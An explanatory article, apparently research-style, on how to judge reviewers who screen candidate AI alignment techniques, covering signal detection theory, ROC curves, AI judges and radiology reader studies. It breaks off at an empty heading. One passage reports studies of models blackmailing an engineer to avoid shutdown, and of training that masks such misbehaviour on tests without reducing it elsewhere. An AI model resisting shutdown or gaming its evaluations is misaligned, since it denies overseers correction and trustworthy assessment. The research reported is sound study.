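# Choosing between sensitive and specific reviewers when screening candidate alignment techniques

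## Screening safety techniques and the two ways to get it wrong

AI safety researchers develop methods for making AI systems do what people intend and avoid harm. Most of these methods begin as short proposals, and only some get the staff and computing time needed for a proper test. A *candidate technique* is a proposed method that has not yet had a full trial. Screening is the decision to advance a candidate to a trial or reject it, and the reviewer is the person or machine that makes that decision.

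Three recent methods show how candidate techniques can vary. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on chats in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma would carry over to cases where the model itself faces one. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between a model's general training and its alignment training, in which the model is trained on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, a description of how it should behave. Both methods were once candidates and have since had good results in trials. The third, "Scientist AI", is still in development at the non-profit LawZero. It pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them, and the designers train the checker to have as little agency as possible.

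Ideas of this kind are plentiful. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They also found that many ideas which sound principled in the abstract fail in practice. Experience does not protect against this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, each of whom had published on the failure in question, and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved every safety benchmark and left the model's general abilities intact. (The researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a result, so this is a harsh test.)

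AI has reduced the need for screening to some extent by making trials easier to run. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues built proposed 1,601 methods, and a trial on a small model took about half an hour of training on one GPU. When trials take so little compute, a lab can try nearly anything. But even those agents screened, since each ranked a few candidates and tested only its top choice. Chen and colleagues also expect that some harder failures will appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them. Screening matters most for techniques aimed at such failures.

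### Who screens

Research leads seem to make the choice inside the large AI companies. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, reports that the evaluation organisation METR studied AI agents within four leading labs and found no evidence that any lab relied on the agents to set research agendas or budgets.

Fellowship programmes also screen ideas, though less visibly. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. An idea can be dropped because a mentor never pitches it or because no fellow chooses it. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, uses the mentor's evaluation and a review of the proposed research to decide who gets a further six months of funding. In recent cohorts, it has accepted about 80% of applicants for this extension.

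Among public funders, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a grant programme with government, corporate and philanthropic backers. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications. Staff judged each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding, including Scientist AI. The programme has since closed to applications, and a similar one is unlikely in 2026, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder, putting about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, by the estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

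Everyone who applies for a MATS extension has already been through the main programme, so the two pools are very different. The gap between 80% and 7% therefore doesn't show that one selection process is stricter than the other.

AI models are the newest reviewers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to judge machine-learning proposals before anyone ran an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals.

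### What it means for a technique to work

Judging whether a reviewer made an error requires knowing whether the technique works, which depends on the test it has to pass. Medicine calls this deciding test the *reference standard*. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. That method can still be wrong. A study of a single test measures agreement between that test and the reference standard, according to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025). The error rates can therefore change when the standard changes, even if the test and the patients stay the same.

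A safety technique can also do well in an experiment and then show no clear gain in production. Wen and colleagues had their AI agents work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. They scored each method from 0 (the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher) to 1 (it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels). One method, which estimates where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects those labels, scored 0.78. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning older methods and reached 0.23. When the team tried the new method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented it badly there, and they may be right. Still, a reviewer who had advanced this idea would have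 been correct judging by the experiment but, so far, mistaken judging by the production result.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to reduce a model's tendency to do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown in a fictional scenario. The obvious remedy was to train the model on good behaviour in very similar scenarios, and the best early version cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 3%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on the advice chats worked as well on the original scenarios with a small fraction of the data, and better on the audits. Both techniques therefore count as working if they only have to pass the original scenarios, but only the advice chats do if they must pass the audits too.

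Chen and colleagues wrote down a fuller standard than most. A method had to:

- improve three to five benchmarks for the target failure, with a score of zero if any one of them failed to improve;
- avoid a clear drop on three tests of general ability.

They then checked leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, on larger models, and in open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure. This is a good standard, but people could still disagree about the results. All ten winning methods scored lower on the instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They all passed because the test has too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Someone who considers a real ten-point loss unacceptable might call several of those winners failures.

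The result also depends on the size of the gain required. In Kanke's study, AI agents proposed experiments and fixed in advance the result that would count as a pass. Four of them proposed much the same experiment, and all three AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the experiments required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

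Some studies evaluate reviewers by reasonable standards that don't measure whether the reviewers pick techniques that work. Baig and colleagues had no trial results for their proposals, so they scored the AI models against the preferences of experienced researchers. Ho and colleagues asked whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis, which it can do even if the hypothesis turns out to be false.

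A technique *works* if it would pass a stated reference standard and is a *dud* if it would not. One such standard is that the technique reduces the target failure on held-out tests (tests not used to develop it) without unacceptable side effects.

### Permission to test and permission to rely

Advancing a technique allows researchers to test it, but does not allow a company to rely on it in a model that the public uses. People easily confuse these two decisions because both approve an idea. Testing an ineffective technique wastes an experiment, while relying on one in deployment leaves the model with a fault that its makers believe they have fixed.

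For example, training on near-copies of the test scenarios was well worth trying as an experiment, and Kutasov and colleagues learned from it. They consider it risky as a safeguard, however, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without much reducing it in general. Anthropic used such data to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorts to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

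Even a successful trial leaves questions about deployment open. Chen and colleagues point out that their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for behaviour in deployment, and that they did not check whether the gains survive heavy further training on other tasks. Screening is an earlier, lower-stakes decision about which techniques get a trial, so a reviewer who is right to be generous at that stage might be wrong to be generous about deployment.

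### Two errors, two rates

Once there is a reference standard, every screening decision falls into one of four boxes.

| | The technique works | The technique does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer advances it** | True positive | False positive: a dud gets a trial |
| **Reviewer rejects it** | False negative: a working technique is lost | True negative |

*Sensitivity* is the share of working techniques that the reviewer advances:

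$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

*Specificity* is the share of non-working techniques that the reviewer rejects:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{true negatives}}{\text{true negatives} + \text{false positives}}$$

The *false-positive rate* is the share of duds that get through, which equals one minus the specificity. The *base rate* is the share of all the techniques under review that work. Sensitivity uses only the left-hand column of the table and specificity only the right-hand one, so neither formula includes the base rate. Both can still change for the same reviewer. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that the error rates of medical tests vary between settings, depending for instance on which tests the patients have already had. Similarly, a reviewer may well do worse on shortlisted proposals than on the full pile.

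Here, "positive" always means "advance this technique". For radiologists, a positive is a suspected cancer, and a false positive, in an audit like *Subsequent mammography reduces recall and increases breast cancer detection*, is a person called back for more tests who turns out not to have cancer. In both fields a positive sends the case on for further work, even though a suspected cancer, unlike a promising technique, is bad news. Safety auditors often call a flaw "positive", which swaps sensitivity and specificity. An auditor with high sensitivity, who catches nearly every flawed technique, has high *specificity* in the terms used here.

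Suppose a lab has 1,000 candidate techniques, of which 100 work, but it doesn't know which ones. The 10% base rate is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple. Two reviewers each screen all 1,000 techniques. Reviewer A is a *sensitive reviewer*, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60. Reviewer B is a *specific reviewer*, with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
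|---|---|---|
| Working techniques advanced (of 100) | 90 | 50 |
| Working techniques rejected | 10 | 50 |
| Duds advanced (of 900) | 360 | 45 |
| Duds rejected | 540 | 855 |
| Trials the lab must run | 450 | 95 |

Reviewer A finds nearly every technique that works but also sends the lab many that don't. Reviewer B saves the lab time but rejects half of the techniques that work. Counting correct verdicts is not a good way to choose between them. B is right about 905 techniques and A about only 630, but a reviewer who rejected every technique unread would be right about 900 and find none that work.

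If the lab follows reviewer A instead of reviewer B, it gets 40 more working techniques but runs 315 more trials on ones that don't work. Which reviewer should it follow?

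## Telling a lenient reviewer from an inaccurate one

Reviewer A wastes more trials and reviewer B rejects more good techniques, but this doesn't show which of them is the better judge. B may just be stricter, in which case the lab could in principle get much the same results from A by asking A to be stricter too. *Signal detection theory* separates how well a reviewer can tell good techniques from bad ones from how strict the reviewer is.

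### Two bell curves and a threshold

Suppose a single number can represent the reviewer's impression of how promising each technique is. Techniques that work look more promising on average, but some duds look excellent on paper and some good ideas look odd. A graph of the impressions therefore has two overlapping bell curves, one for the duds and one, further to the right, for the techniques that work. The reviewer picks a *threshold* and advances everything above it.

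The simplest version of the theory assumes that both bell curves are normal distributions of the same width. Take that width (one standard deviation) as the unit, put the centre of the duds' curve at 0, and call the centre of the other curve $d'$ ("d-prime"). If the threshold is at $t$, the shares of the two curves above it are

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(d' - t), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \Phi(-t)$$

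where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Let $z$ be the function that undoes $\Phi$, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Then $z(\text{sensitivity}) = d' - t$ and $z(\text{false-positive rate}) = -t$. Subtracting the second from the first removes the threshold:

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

d′ measures *discrimination*, how well the reviewer separates working techniques from duds, regardless of the threshold. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. With a d′ of 3 and a threshold halfway between the curves, a reviewer correctly judges about 93% of working techniques and 93% of duds.

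Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing because it isn't the share of working techniques advanced. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, uses the word that way. It pairs d′ with a measure of strictness called the criterion, $c$, which is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(\text{sensitivity}) + z(\text{false-positive rate})\big]$$

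A positive $c$ means a strict reviewer and a negative one means a lenient reviewer. For the two reviewers in the example:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.64 |
| Criterion | −0.51 | 0.82 |

B is a slightly better judge than A, but nearly all of the difference between them comes from their thresholds. If B were lenient enough to let through 40% of duds, as A does, B would advance 92 of the 100 working techniques, compared with A's 90. If A were strict enough to let through only 5% of duds, as B does, A would advance 46, compared with B's 50.

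### The ROC curve

Now slide one reviewer's threshold from very strict to very lenient and plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at each step. The result is the *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a name left over from radar). Under the equal-width assumption its formula is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi\big(d' + z(\text{false-positive rate})\big)$$

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the reviewer rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where the reviewer accepts everything. Guessing produces a straight diagonal between those corners, and the more accurate the reviewer, the further the curve bends above it towards the top left. The reviewer's *operating point* is the point on the curve where they actually work, and becoming more lenient moves it along the same curve towards the top right.

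A reviewer with a d′ of 1.6, for instance, can find 48% of working techniques while letting through 5% of duds, 62% while letting through 10%, 78% while letting through 20%, or 91% while letting through 40%. Each additional percentage point of sensitivity means letting through more duds than the last. The best balance depends on how harmful each type of error is and on how many techniques in the pool work.

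A single operating point gives d′ only if the two bell curves have the same width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small language models by comparing the probabilities each model gave to its correct and wrong answers. The widths differed in all 42 conditions, and in the most extreme one the probabilities for wrong answers were about half as spread out as those for correct answers. When the widths differ, the d′ calculated from one point changes as the threshold moves, even if the reviewer's ability doesn't, so it would be a mistake to prefer B to A because of a d′ gap of 0.1.

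A lab can also reach operating points that neither reviewer has by sending each technique to A or B at random. Its overall rates then fall on the straight line between the two reviewers' points, and it can choose where by changing the odds. The same is true of one reviewer who switches at random between two thresholds, as Chan, Gentzkow and Yu point out in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2019).

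This gives a simple test for a third reviewer. Say that reviewer C has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.25. By sending about 57% of techniques to A and the rest to B, the lab would let through the same share of duds as C does but advance 73% of the working techniques instead of 65%. C lies below the line, so the lab should never use C alone. (C's opinion may still be worth having alongside the others, if C notices things that they miss.)

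### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarise an ROC curve by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working technique looks more promising to the reviewer than a randomly chosen dud. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. With bell curves of equal width, the AUC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, which is 0.86 for A and 0.88 for B.

The AUC is a reasonable summary when one reviewer's ROC curve lies entirely above the other's, but it can mislead when the curves cross. For example, two more reviewers, D and E, might both have an AUC of 0.80. E's bell curves for working techniques and duds have the same width. D's bell curve is twice as wide for working techniques as for duds, perhaps because D recognises good ideas in one speciality immediately and can't tell much about the rest.

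| Share of duds let through | Working techniques D advances | Working techniques E advances |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 32% |
| 40% | 79% | 83% |

A lab that can run only a few trials should much prefer D, and one that can run many should slightly prefer E. The AUC doesn't show this because it averages over every threshold, including many that no lab would use. For this reason, Chan and colleagues count one decision-maker as more skilled than another only if its curve is never below the other's. By this standard, some pairs, including D and E, can't be ranked.

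The AUC also doesn't show a reviewer's position on the curve. Two reviewers with the same AUC can have very different thresholds and, as Cacioli notes, would need different remedies.

### Telling AI reviewers to be strict

If leniency is only a matter of threshold, asking for stricter judgements should fix it. Ho and colleagues tried this with AI reviewers in SoundnessBench. They began with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR 2022–2026, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper for soundness. They kept papers on which reasonably confident reviewers agreed, then classed those with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound. Dropping the papers in between left 641 sound and 458 unsound. An AI model then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results, to produce 1,099 proposals.

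The twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts. The standard one asked for a reasoned verdict of high or low rigour. The strict one told the model to answer "low" unless the plan clearly showed strong controls, baselines and measures.

The labels have an obvious weakness, which is that the ICLR reviewers had read the results and the models had not. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The average rates for the twelve models, with the d′ that each pair of rates implies, were:

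| Labels and prompt | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR scores, standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 0.75 |
| ICLR scores, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| Experts (327 proposals), standard prompt | 64.8% | 91.1% | 0.97 |
| Experts (327 proposals), strict prompt | 15.0% | 32.5% | 0.58 |

The strict prompt stopped most of the unsound proposals, but also nearly two-thirds of the sound ones. It greatly raised the models' threshold for approval without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Mislabelled papers don't seem to explain why the models rejected so many sound proposals. When Ho and colleagues counted only sound papers that ICLR had also selected for a talk or a spotlight, the models still rejected 61% under the strict prompt.

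These values of d′ are rough because they come from rates averaged over models with different thresholds, which makes discrimination look worse than it is. For instance, averaging A's rates with B's gives a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.225, which implies a d′ of 1.28, although neither reviewer is below 1.5. Calculating d′ separately for each model, using the ICLR labels, gives a similar result. Two models approved almost nothing under the strict prompt, so their d′ there is meaningless. For the other ten, the average d′ fell from about 0.85 to 0.64, with a clear drop in seven models and little change in three.

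Whether the strict prompt made the models worse judges is less certain. If sound proposals vary less in apparent promise than unsound ones, the measured d′ will fall as the threshold rises even if the ROC curve doesn't change. Two points per model are too few to rule this out, but they show no sign that the strict prompt improved the models' judgment.

Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 responded very differently to the same instruction. Under the standard prompt, Opus approved 97.2% of sound proposals and 71.8% of unsound ones, a d′ of about 1.33. The strict prompt lowered those rates to 66.4% and 27.8%, a d′ of about 1.01. Opus's errors were now split more evenly between sound and unsound proposals, and its Macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the two groups equally, rose from 60.2 to 69.1, although it was no better at telling them apart.

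Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 had a much stricter threshold than Opus, approving 74.6% of sound proposals and 35.4% of unsound ones (a d′ of about 1.04). When told to be strict, it rejected all 1,099 proposals. Comparing only the two models' false-positive rates under the standard prompt would have made GPT-5.4 look like the better judge, even though Opus was better at separating sound proposals from unsound ones.

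The same confusion can arise with model size. Ho and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3.5, an open model family, and found that the larger ones were more permissive. The false-positive rate rose from 69.0% with 2 billion parameters to 80.8% with 35 billion. But sensitivity rose too, from 71.8% to 92.8%, so d′ went from about 0.1, which is close to guessing, to 0.6. Since the large model was more accurate as well as more lenient, a lab would do better to keep it and find a way to raise its threshold.

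Ho and colleagues also tried ScholarEval, an AI system that looks up related papers and scores each idea out of 10, so the user can choose the cutoff. On the 350 proposals for which it could score every method, a cutoff of 6 approved every proposal, and a cutoff of 7 still approved 97% of the unsound ones. At 8, it approved 73.3% of the sound proposals and 66.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues consider this a modest improvement because its Macro F1 was higher than that of either the standard or the strict prompt on the same proposals. But its d′ was only about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for the standard prompt and 0.7 for the strict one. The figures are noisy because only 103 of these proposals were unsound, but the higher Macro F1 seems to reflect a better-balanced threshold rather than better judgement.

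Discrimination also depends on which proposals the reviewer has to tell apart. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%, equivalent to a d′ of about 3. The same model's d′ was only about 1 for flaws that real researchers had left in their plans. A rule based only on a proposal's length had a d′ of about 0.55, higher than two of the twelve models under the standard prompt. A d′ measured on one pool of techniques may therefore be a poor guide to how well the reviewer will do on another.

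### Better ways to move a threshold

A new prompt may change how a model judges as well as how strict it is, and so may other settings. Cacioli expected that raising a model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, would shift only the threshold. It shifted the threshold but also raised the AUC, by 0.07 to 0.15 across the full range of temperatures. (The models didn't know more at high temperatures. In fact they gave fewer correct answers, but their right and wrong answers became easier to tell apart.)

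A cleaner method is to ask the AI reviewer for a graded score and then choose the cutoff oneself. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for comparing AI judges. They argue that two judges at their default thresholds are arbitrary points on two different curves, and the one that catches more can be the worse judge. They also declined to build a curve by varying the prompt. The method needs scores that are spread out enough for a cutoff to separate them, which is a problem for ScholarEval because nearly all of its scores were above 7.

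With human reviewers, a lab can set a quota. Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, tested one on five experienced breast radiologists. Each read the same 200 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least two months apart. In the first session they could recall as many women for further tests as they liked. In the second they could recall at most 30, and in the third at most 20. The medians for the five readers were:

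| | No limit | At most 30 recalls | At most 20 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| d′ implied by the medians | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Reported AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues conclude that the tightest limit significantly reduced the radiologists' performance. AUC fell, but d′ barely changed, which suggests that the readers moved along much the same ROC curve. The fall in AUC seems to come from the scoring. The radiologists gave confidence ratings only to the cases they recalled, so a tighter limit left fewer ratings with which to draw the curve. With only one operating point, the area under the two straight lines through it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the two limited sessions that average is 0.785 and 0.75, almost exactly the reported AUCs. A second measure, which also accounted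 for whether readers had marked the right spot, showed no significant change.

One of the five readers seems to have got worse, with d′ dropping from about 2.1 to 1.35 between the first and last sessions, while the others changed by about 0.2 or less. With only 20 cancers in the study, each miss lowers a reader's sensitivity by five percentage points, so chance could account for much of this. Still, the quota appears to have done what the strict prompt was meant to do. This may be because a reader with a limited number of recalls has to work out which cases are the most suspicious, whereas a model told to reject when in doubt can reject everything.

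### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In these experiments the same reviewers worked under different rules. A lab more often has to compare different people, who differ in both threshold and ability. Chan and colleagues compared 3,199 radiologists who read 4.66 million chest X-rays in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. X-rays generally went to whoever was on call, so radiologists working at the same place and time saw much the same mix of patients.

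Chan and colleagues calculated two rates for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and the miss rate is the share of all patients who left without a diagnosis but received one within ten days. Diagnosing pneumonia corresponds to advancing a technique, and a miss corresponds to rejecting one that works.

If the radiologists differed only in their thresholds, they would all lie on the same ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more patients would miss no more cases than the others. Each extra diagnosis can prevent at most one miss, so the miss rate should fall by between 0 and 1 points for each additional percentage point of diagnoses. Reviewers A and B pass this test, since A advances 355 more techniques than B and loses 40 fewer good ones. The radiologists failed it, because their miss rate rose by about 0.29 points for each extra point of diagnoses,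 and by 0.34 in the 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were most evenly distributed among radiologists. The radiologists who diagnosed at higher rates must therefore have been, on the whole, less accurate.

The same comparison would work for reviewers of safety techniques who screen similar pools, if the lab knew which rejected techniques worked. A reviewer who advances more techniques than a colleague and rejects fewer good ones may just be more lenient. If the reviewer advances more techniques but also rejects more good ones, they are the worse judge at that threshold, and changing the threshold won't make the two reviewers equivalent.

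To find out how much of the variation came from skill, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist has a level of skill (how closely their reading tracks the patient's true condition) and a preference (how much worse they consider a miss than a needless diagnosis). In the model, giving everyone the same skill would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of that in miss rates. Giving everyone the same preference would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and have no significant effect on miss rates. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, including bell-shaped readings and an estimate that a third of the X-rays had nothing to do with suspected pneumonia, but the rising miss rate does not. An apparent preference could also be a mistake, since a radiologist who misjudges their own skill will choose the wrong threshold.

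Under the model, the less accurate radiologists also had a reason to diagnose more. On average, the radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as a needless diagnosis. A radiologist who holds that view and knows that their readings are unreliable should diagnose more of the doubtful cases, so leniency can be a sensible response to poor accuracy. But if the disease is rare and the radiologist has almost no skill, the best policy is to diagnose nobody.

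This is why imposing one threshold on everyone can do harm, since it stops the weaker readers from compensating for their weakness. A lab that considered a lost technique much worse than a wasted trial would run the same risk if it ordered all its reviewers to be equally strict. A reviewer with a shaky grasp of some area would have to start rejecting ideas they had been right to let through.

Chan and colleagues simulated such a rule, using a scale on which 0 is current practice and 1 is a world without errors. The best single threshold scored −0.002, with a standard error of 0.015. Needless diagnoses fell slightly and misses rose slightly. In *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, they write that a fixed threshold would lead to worse outcomes. That claim is too strong, because the estimate can't be distinguished from no effect. The simulation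 does suggest that adjusting thresholds would have gained little in these hospitals, since even tailoring each threshold to the radiologist's skill scored only 0.004.

Improving judgement scored far higher. Bringing the weakest quarter of radiologists up to the skill of the 25th percentile scored 0.059, and pooling the readings of two randomly paired radiologists scored 0.348. Chan and colleagues treat the second figure as an upper bound because it assumes independent errors, and radiologists who work in the same place may well make some of the same errors.

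## Measuring a reviewer's error rates with a reader study

To calculate a reviewer's sensitivity, a lab has to know how many working techniques the reviewer rejected. Routine screening rarely provides this number, because labs don't usually test what they have rejected. A *reader study* avoids this problem by giving several reviewers the same cases, whose true status the organisers already know. Radiologists use these studies to compare scanners, software and one another, and call the standard version the *multi-reader multi-case* design.

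### How a reader study works

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, wanted to know whether an AI program called Vis-BUS helps radiologists recognise breast cancer. Their study had five steps:

1. They assembled the cases, taking all 129 eligible cancers from one hospital's records for 2015 to 2020 and a random sample of 129 benign lesions.
2. They fixed the reference standard. Biopsies had confirmed every cancer. For the benign lesions, they accepted either a biopsy or at least 12 months of stable images.
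3. Six radiologists read all 258 cases independently, without seeing the patients' clinical or pathology records.
4. For each case, the radiologist decided whether to recall the patient for a biopsy or further tests. These decisions give the sensitivity and specificity, and so the operating point.
5. The radiologist also scored each case from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant). These scores give the ROC curve and the AUC.

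The radiologists read everything again after a two-week break, in a new order and with the AI's assessment on the screen, because the team was comparing two conditions. A lab that only wants to measure its reviewers' error rates needs one round.

In *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, Gallas (2022) recommends collecting the yes-or-no decision before the graded score. Most clinicians have never given such scores, so they need written instructions and a scoring rubric. Gallas advises against asking for probabilities, since the scores only have to rank the cases. Readers should also score the cases they reject. Otherwise the AUC can fall just because readers became stricter, as in the recall-quota experiment.

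Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with the same design in Singapore. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Without AI, the consultants found 68.5% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the other women. The junior residents found 56.9% and cleared 94.6%. Because the consultants did better on both measures, they were more accurate, not just more willing to report cancer.

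### Why readers and cases both count as samples

If six reviewers find 80% of the working techniques in a test set, that figure depends partly on which reviewers and techniques were included. A lab usually wants a result that would hold for other reviewers and other techniques. Gallas makes this the aim of the analysis in another tutorial, *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (2022).

A study can account for variation among readers but not among cases. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) gave 35 readers the same 30 mammograms, 10 of which showed cancer. Their AI model found 80% of the cancers and the human readers found 63% on average, a difference they report as significant (p = 0.043). But their test accounts only for variation among readers and treats the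 ten cancers as fixed. Finding eight out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 49% to 94%. They also chose the AI's cutoff because it worked best on these same 30 cases. Lewis and colleagues call the study exploratory, and the result may well not hold for another ten cancers.

Two methods allow for both kinds of chance. Hillis and Schartz (2018) explain them in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*. The *Obuchowski–Rockette* method starts with one measure of accuracy, often the AUC, for each reader under each condition. It models the figure for reader $j$ under condition $i$ as

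$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$\mu$ is the overall average, and $\tau_i$ is the effect of the condition, such as having AI help. $R_j$ is how much better or worse this reader is than the average reader, and $(\tau R)_{ij}$ is how much more or less the condition helps this reader than it helps others. $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error, which includes chance variation in which cases were chosen. All the readers see the same cases, so an unusually hard set lowers everyone's results, and these errors are correlated across readers.

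If $C$ is the covariance between two readers' errors under the same condition, the variance of the average over $J$ readers is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_{\tau R}^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 - C}{J} + C$$

Adding readers shrinks the first term but does not change the final $C$. Only adding cases can reduce $C$, so the 35 readers in Lewis and colleagues' study could not make up for its small sample of ten cancers.

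The *Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz* method reaches the same place by another route. It recalculates each reader's accuracy with one case left out, then with the next case left out, and so on. In *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, the researchers did this for each of 56 cases. With $c$ cases, the contribution of case $k$ is

$$Y_{ijk} = c\,\hat\theta_{ij} - (c-1)\,\hat\theta_{ij(k)}$$

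where $\hat\theta_{ij(k)}$ is the accuracy without case $k$. An analysis of variance then separates the variation due to readers from the variation due to cases. Both methods estimate the difference between two conditions, with a margin of error that covers new readers and new cases. According to Hillis and Schartz, they are equivalent when every reader reads every case under every condition and both use the same AUC estimate and this leave-one-out procedure.

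A lab choosing between reviewers A and B cares about those two people, so it should treat the readers as fixed and only the cases as random. A lab that wants to know whether a new checklist would help future reviewers should treat both as random. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for the second kind of study. In their worked example, an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 requires 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

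### Why the curve is not enough

In the ultrasound study, the average AUC rose from 0.921 without AI to 0.953 with it (p = 0.002). Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), and neither were the changes in sensitivity and specificity. The AUC can rise significantly when accuracy does not, because the AUC uses the whole ranking of the cases, whereas accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls. The AI may still have affected decisions, since the margin of error for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 11.9.

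The averages also hide opposite changes in individual readers. Two of the six radiologists changed as follows, with the counts and d′ worked out from their published rates:

| | Cancers recalled (of 129) | Benign lesions recalled (of 129) | AUC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1, alone | 117 | 32 | 0.944 | 2.0 |
| Reader 1, with AI | 125 | 47 | 0.952 | 2.2 |
| Reader 2, alone | 125 | 62 | 0.913 | 1.9 |
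| Reader 2, with AI | 122 | 35 | 0.937 | 2.2 |

With AI, Reader 1 became more lenient and Reader 2 became stricter. The AUCs alone would show a screening programme two small improvements, but not that Reader 1 was now sending 15 more patients with benign lesions for tests and Reader 2 was sending 27 fewer. A lab would want the same numbers for its reviewers, because it has to run a trial of every dud they advance.

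The operating point can also mislead on its own. Reader 1's AUC and d′ both rose slightly while accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.2%, so accuracy alone would have suggested worse judgement. The programme needs the operating point to see how a reader will actually perform, along with the curve to see how well that reader could perform.

### What published reader studies leave out

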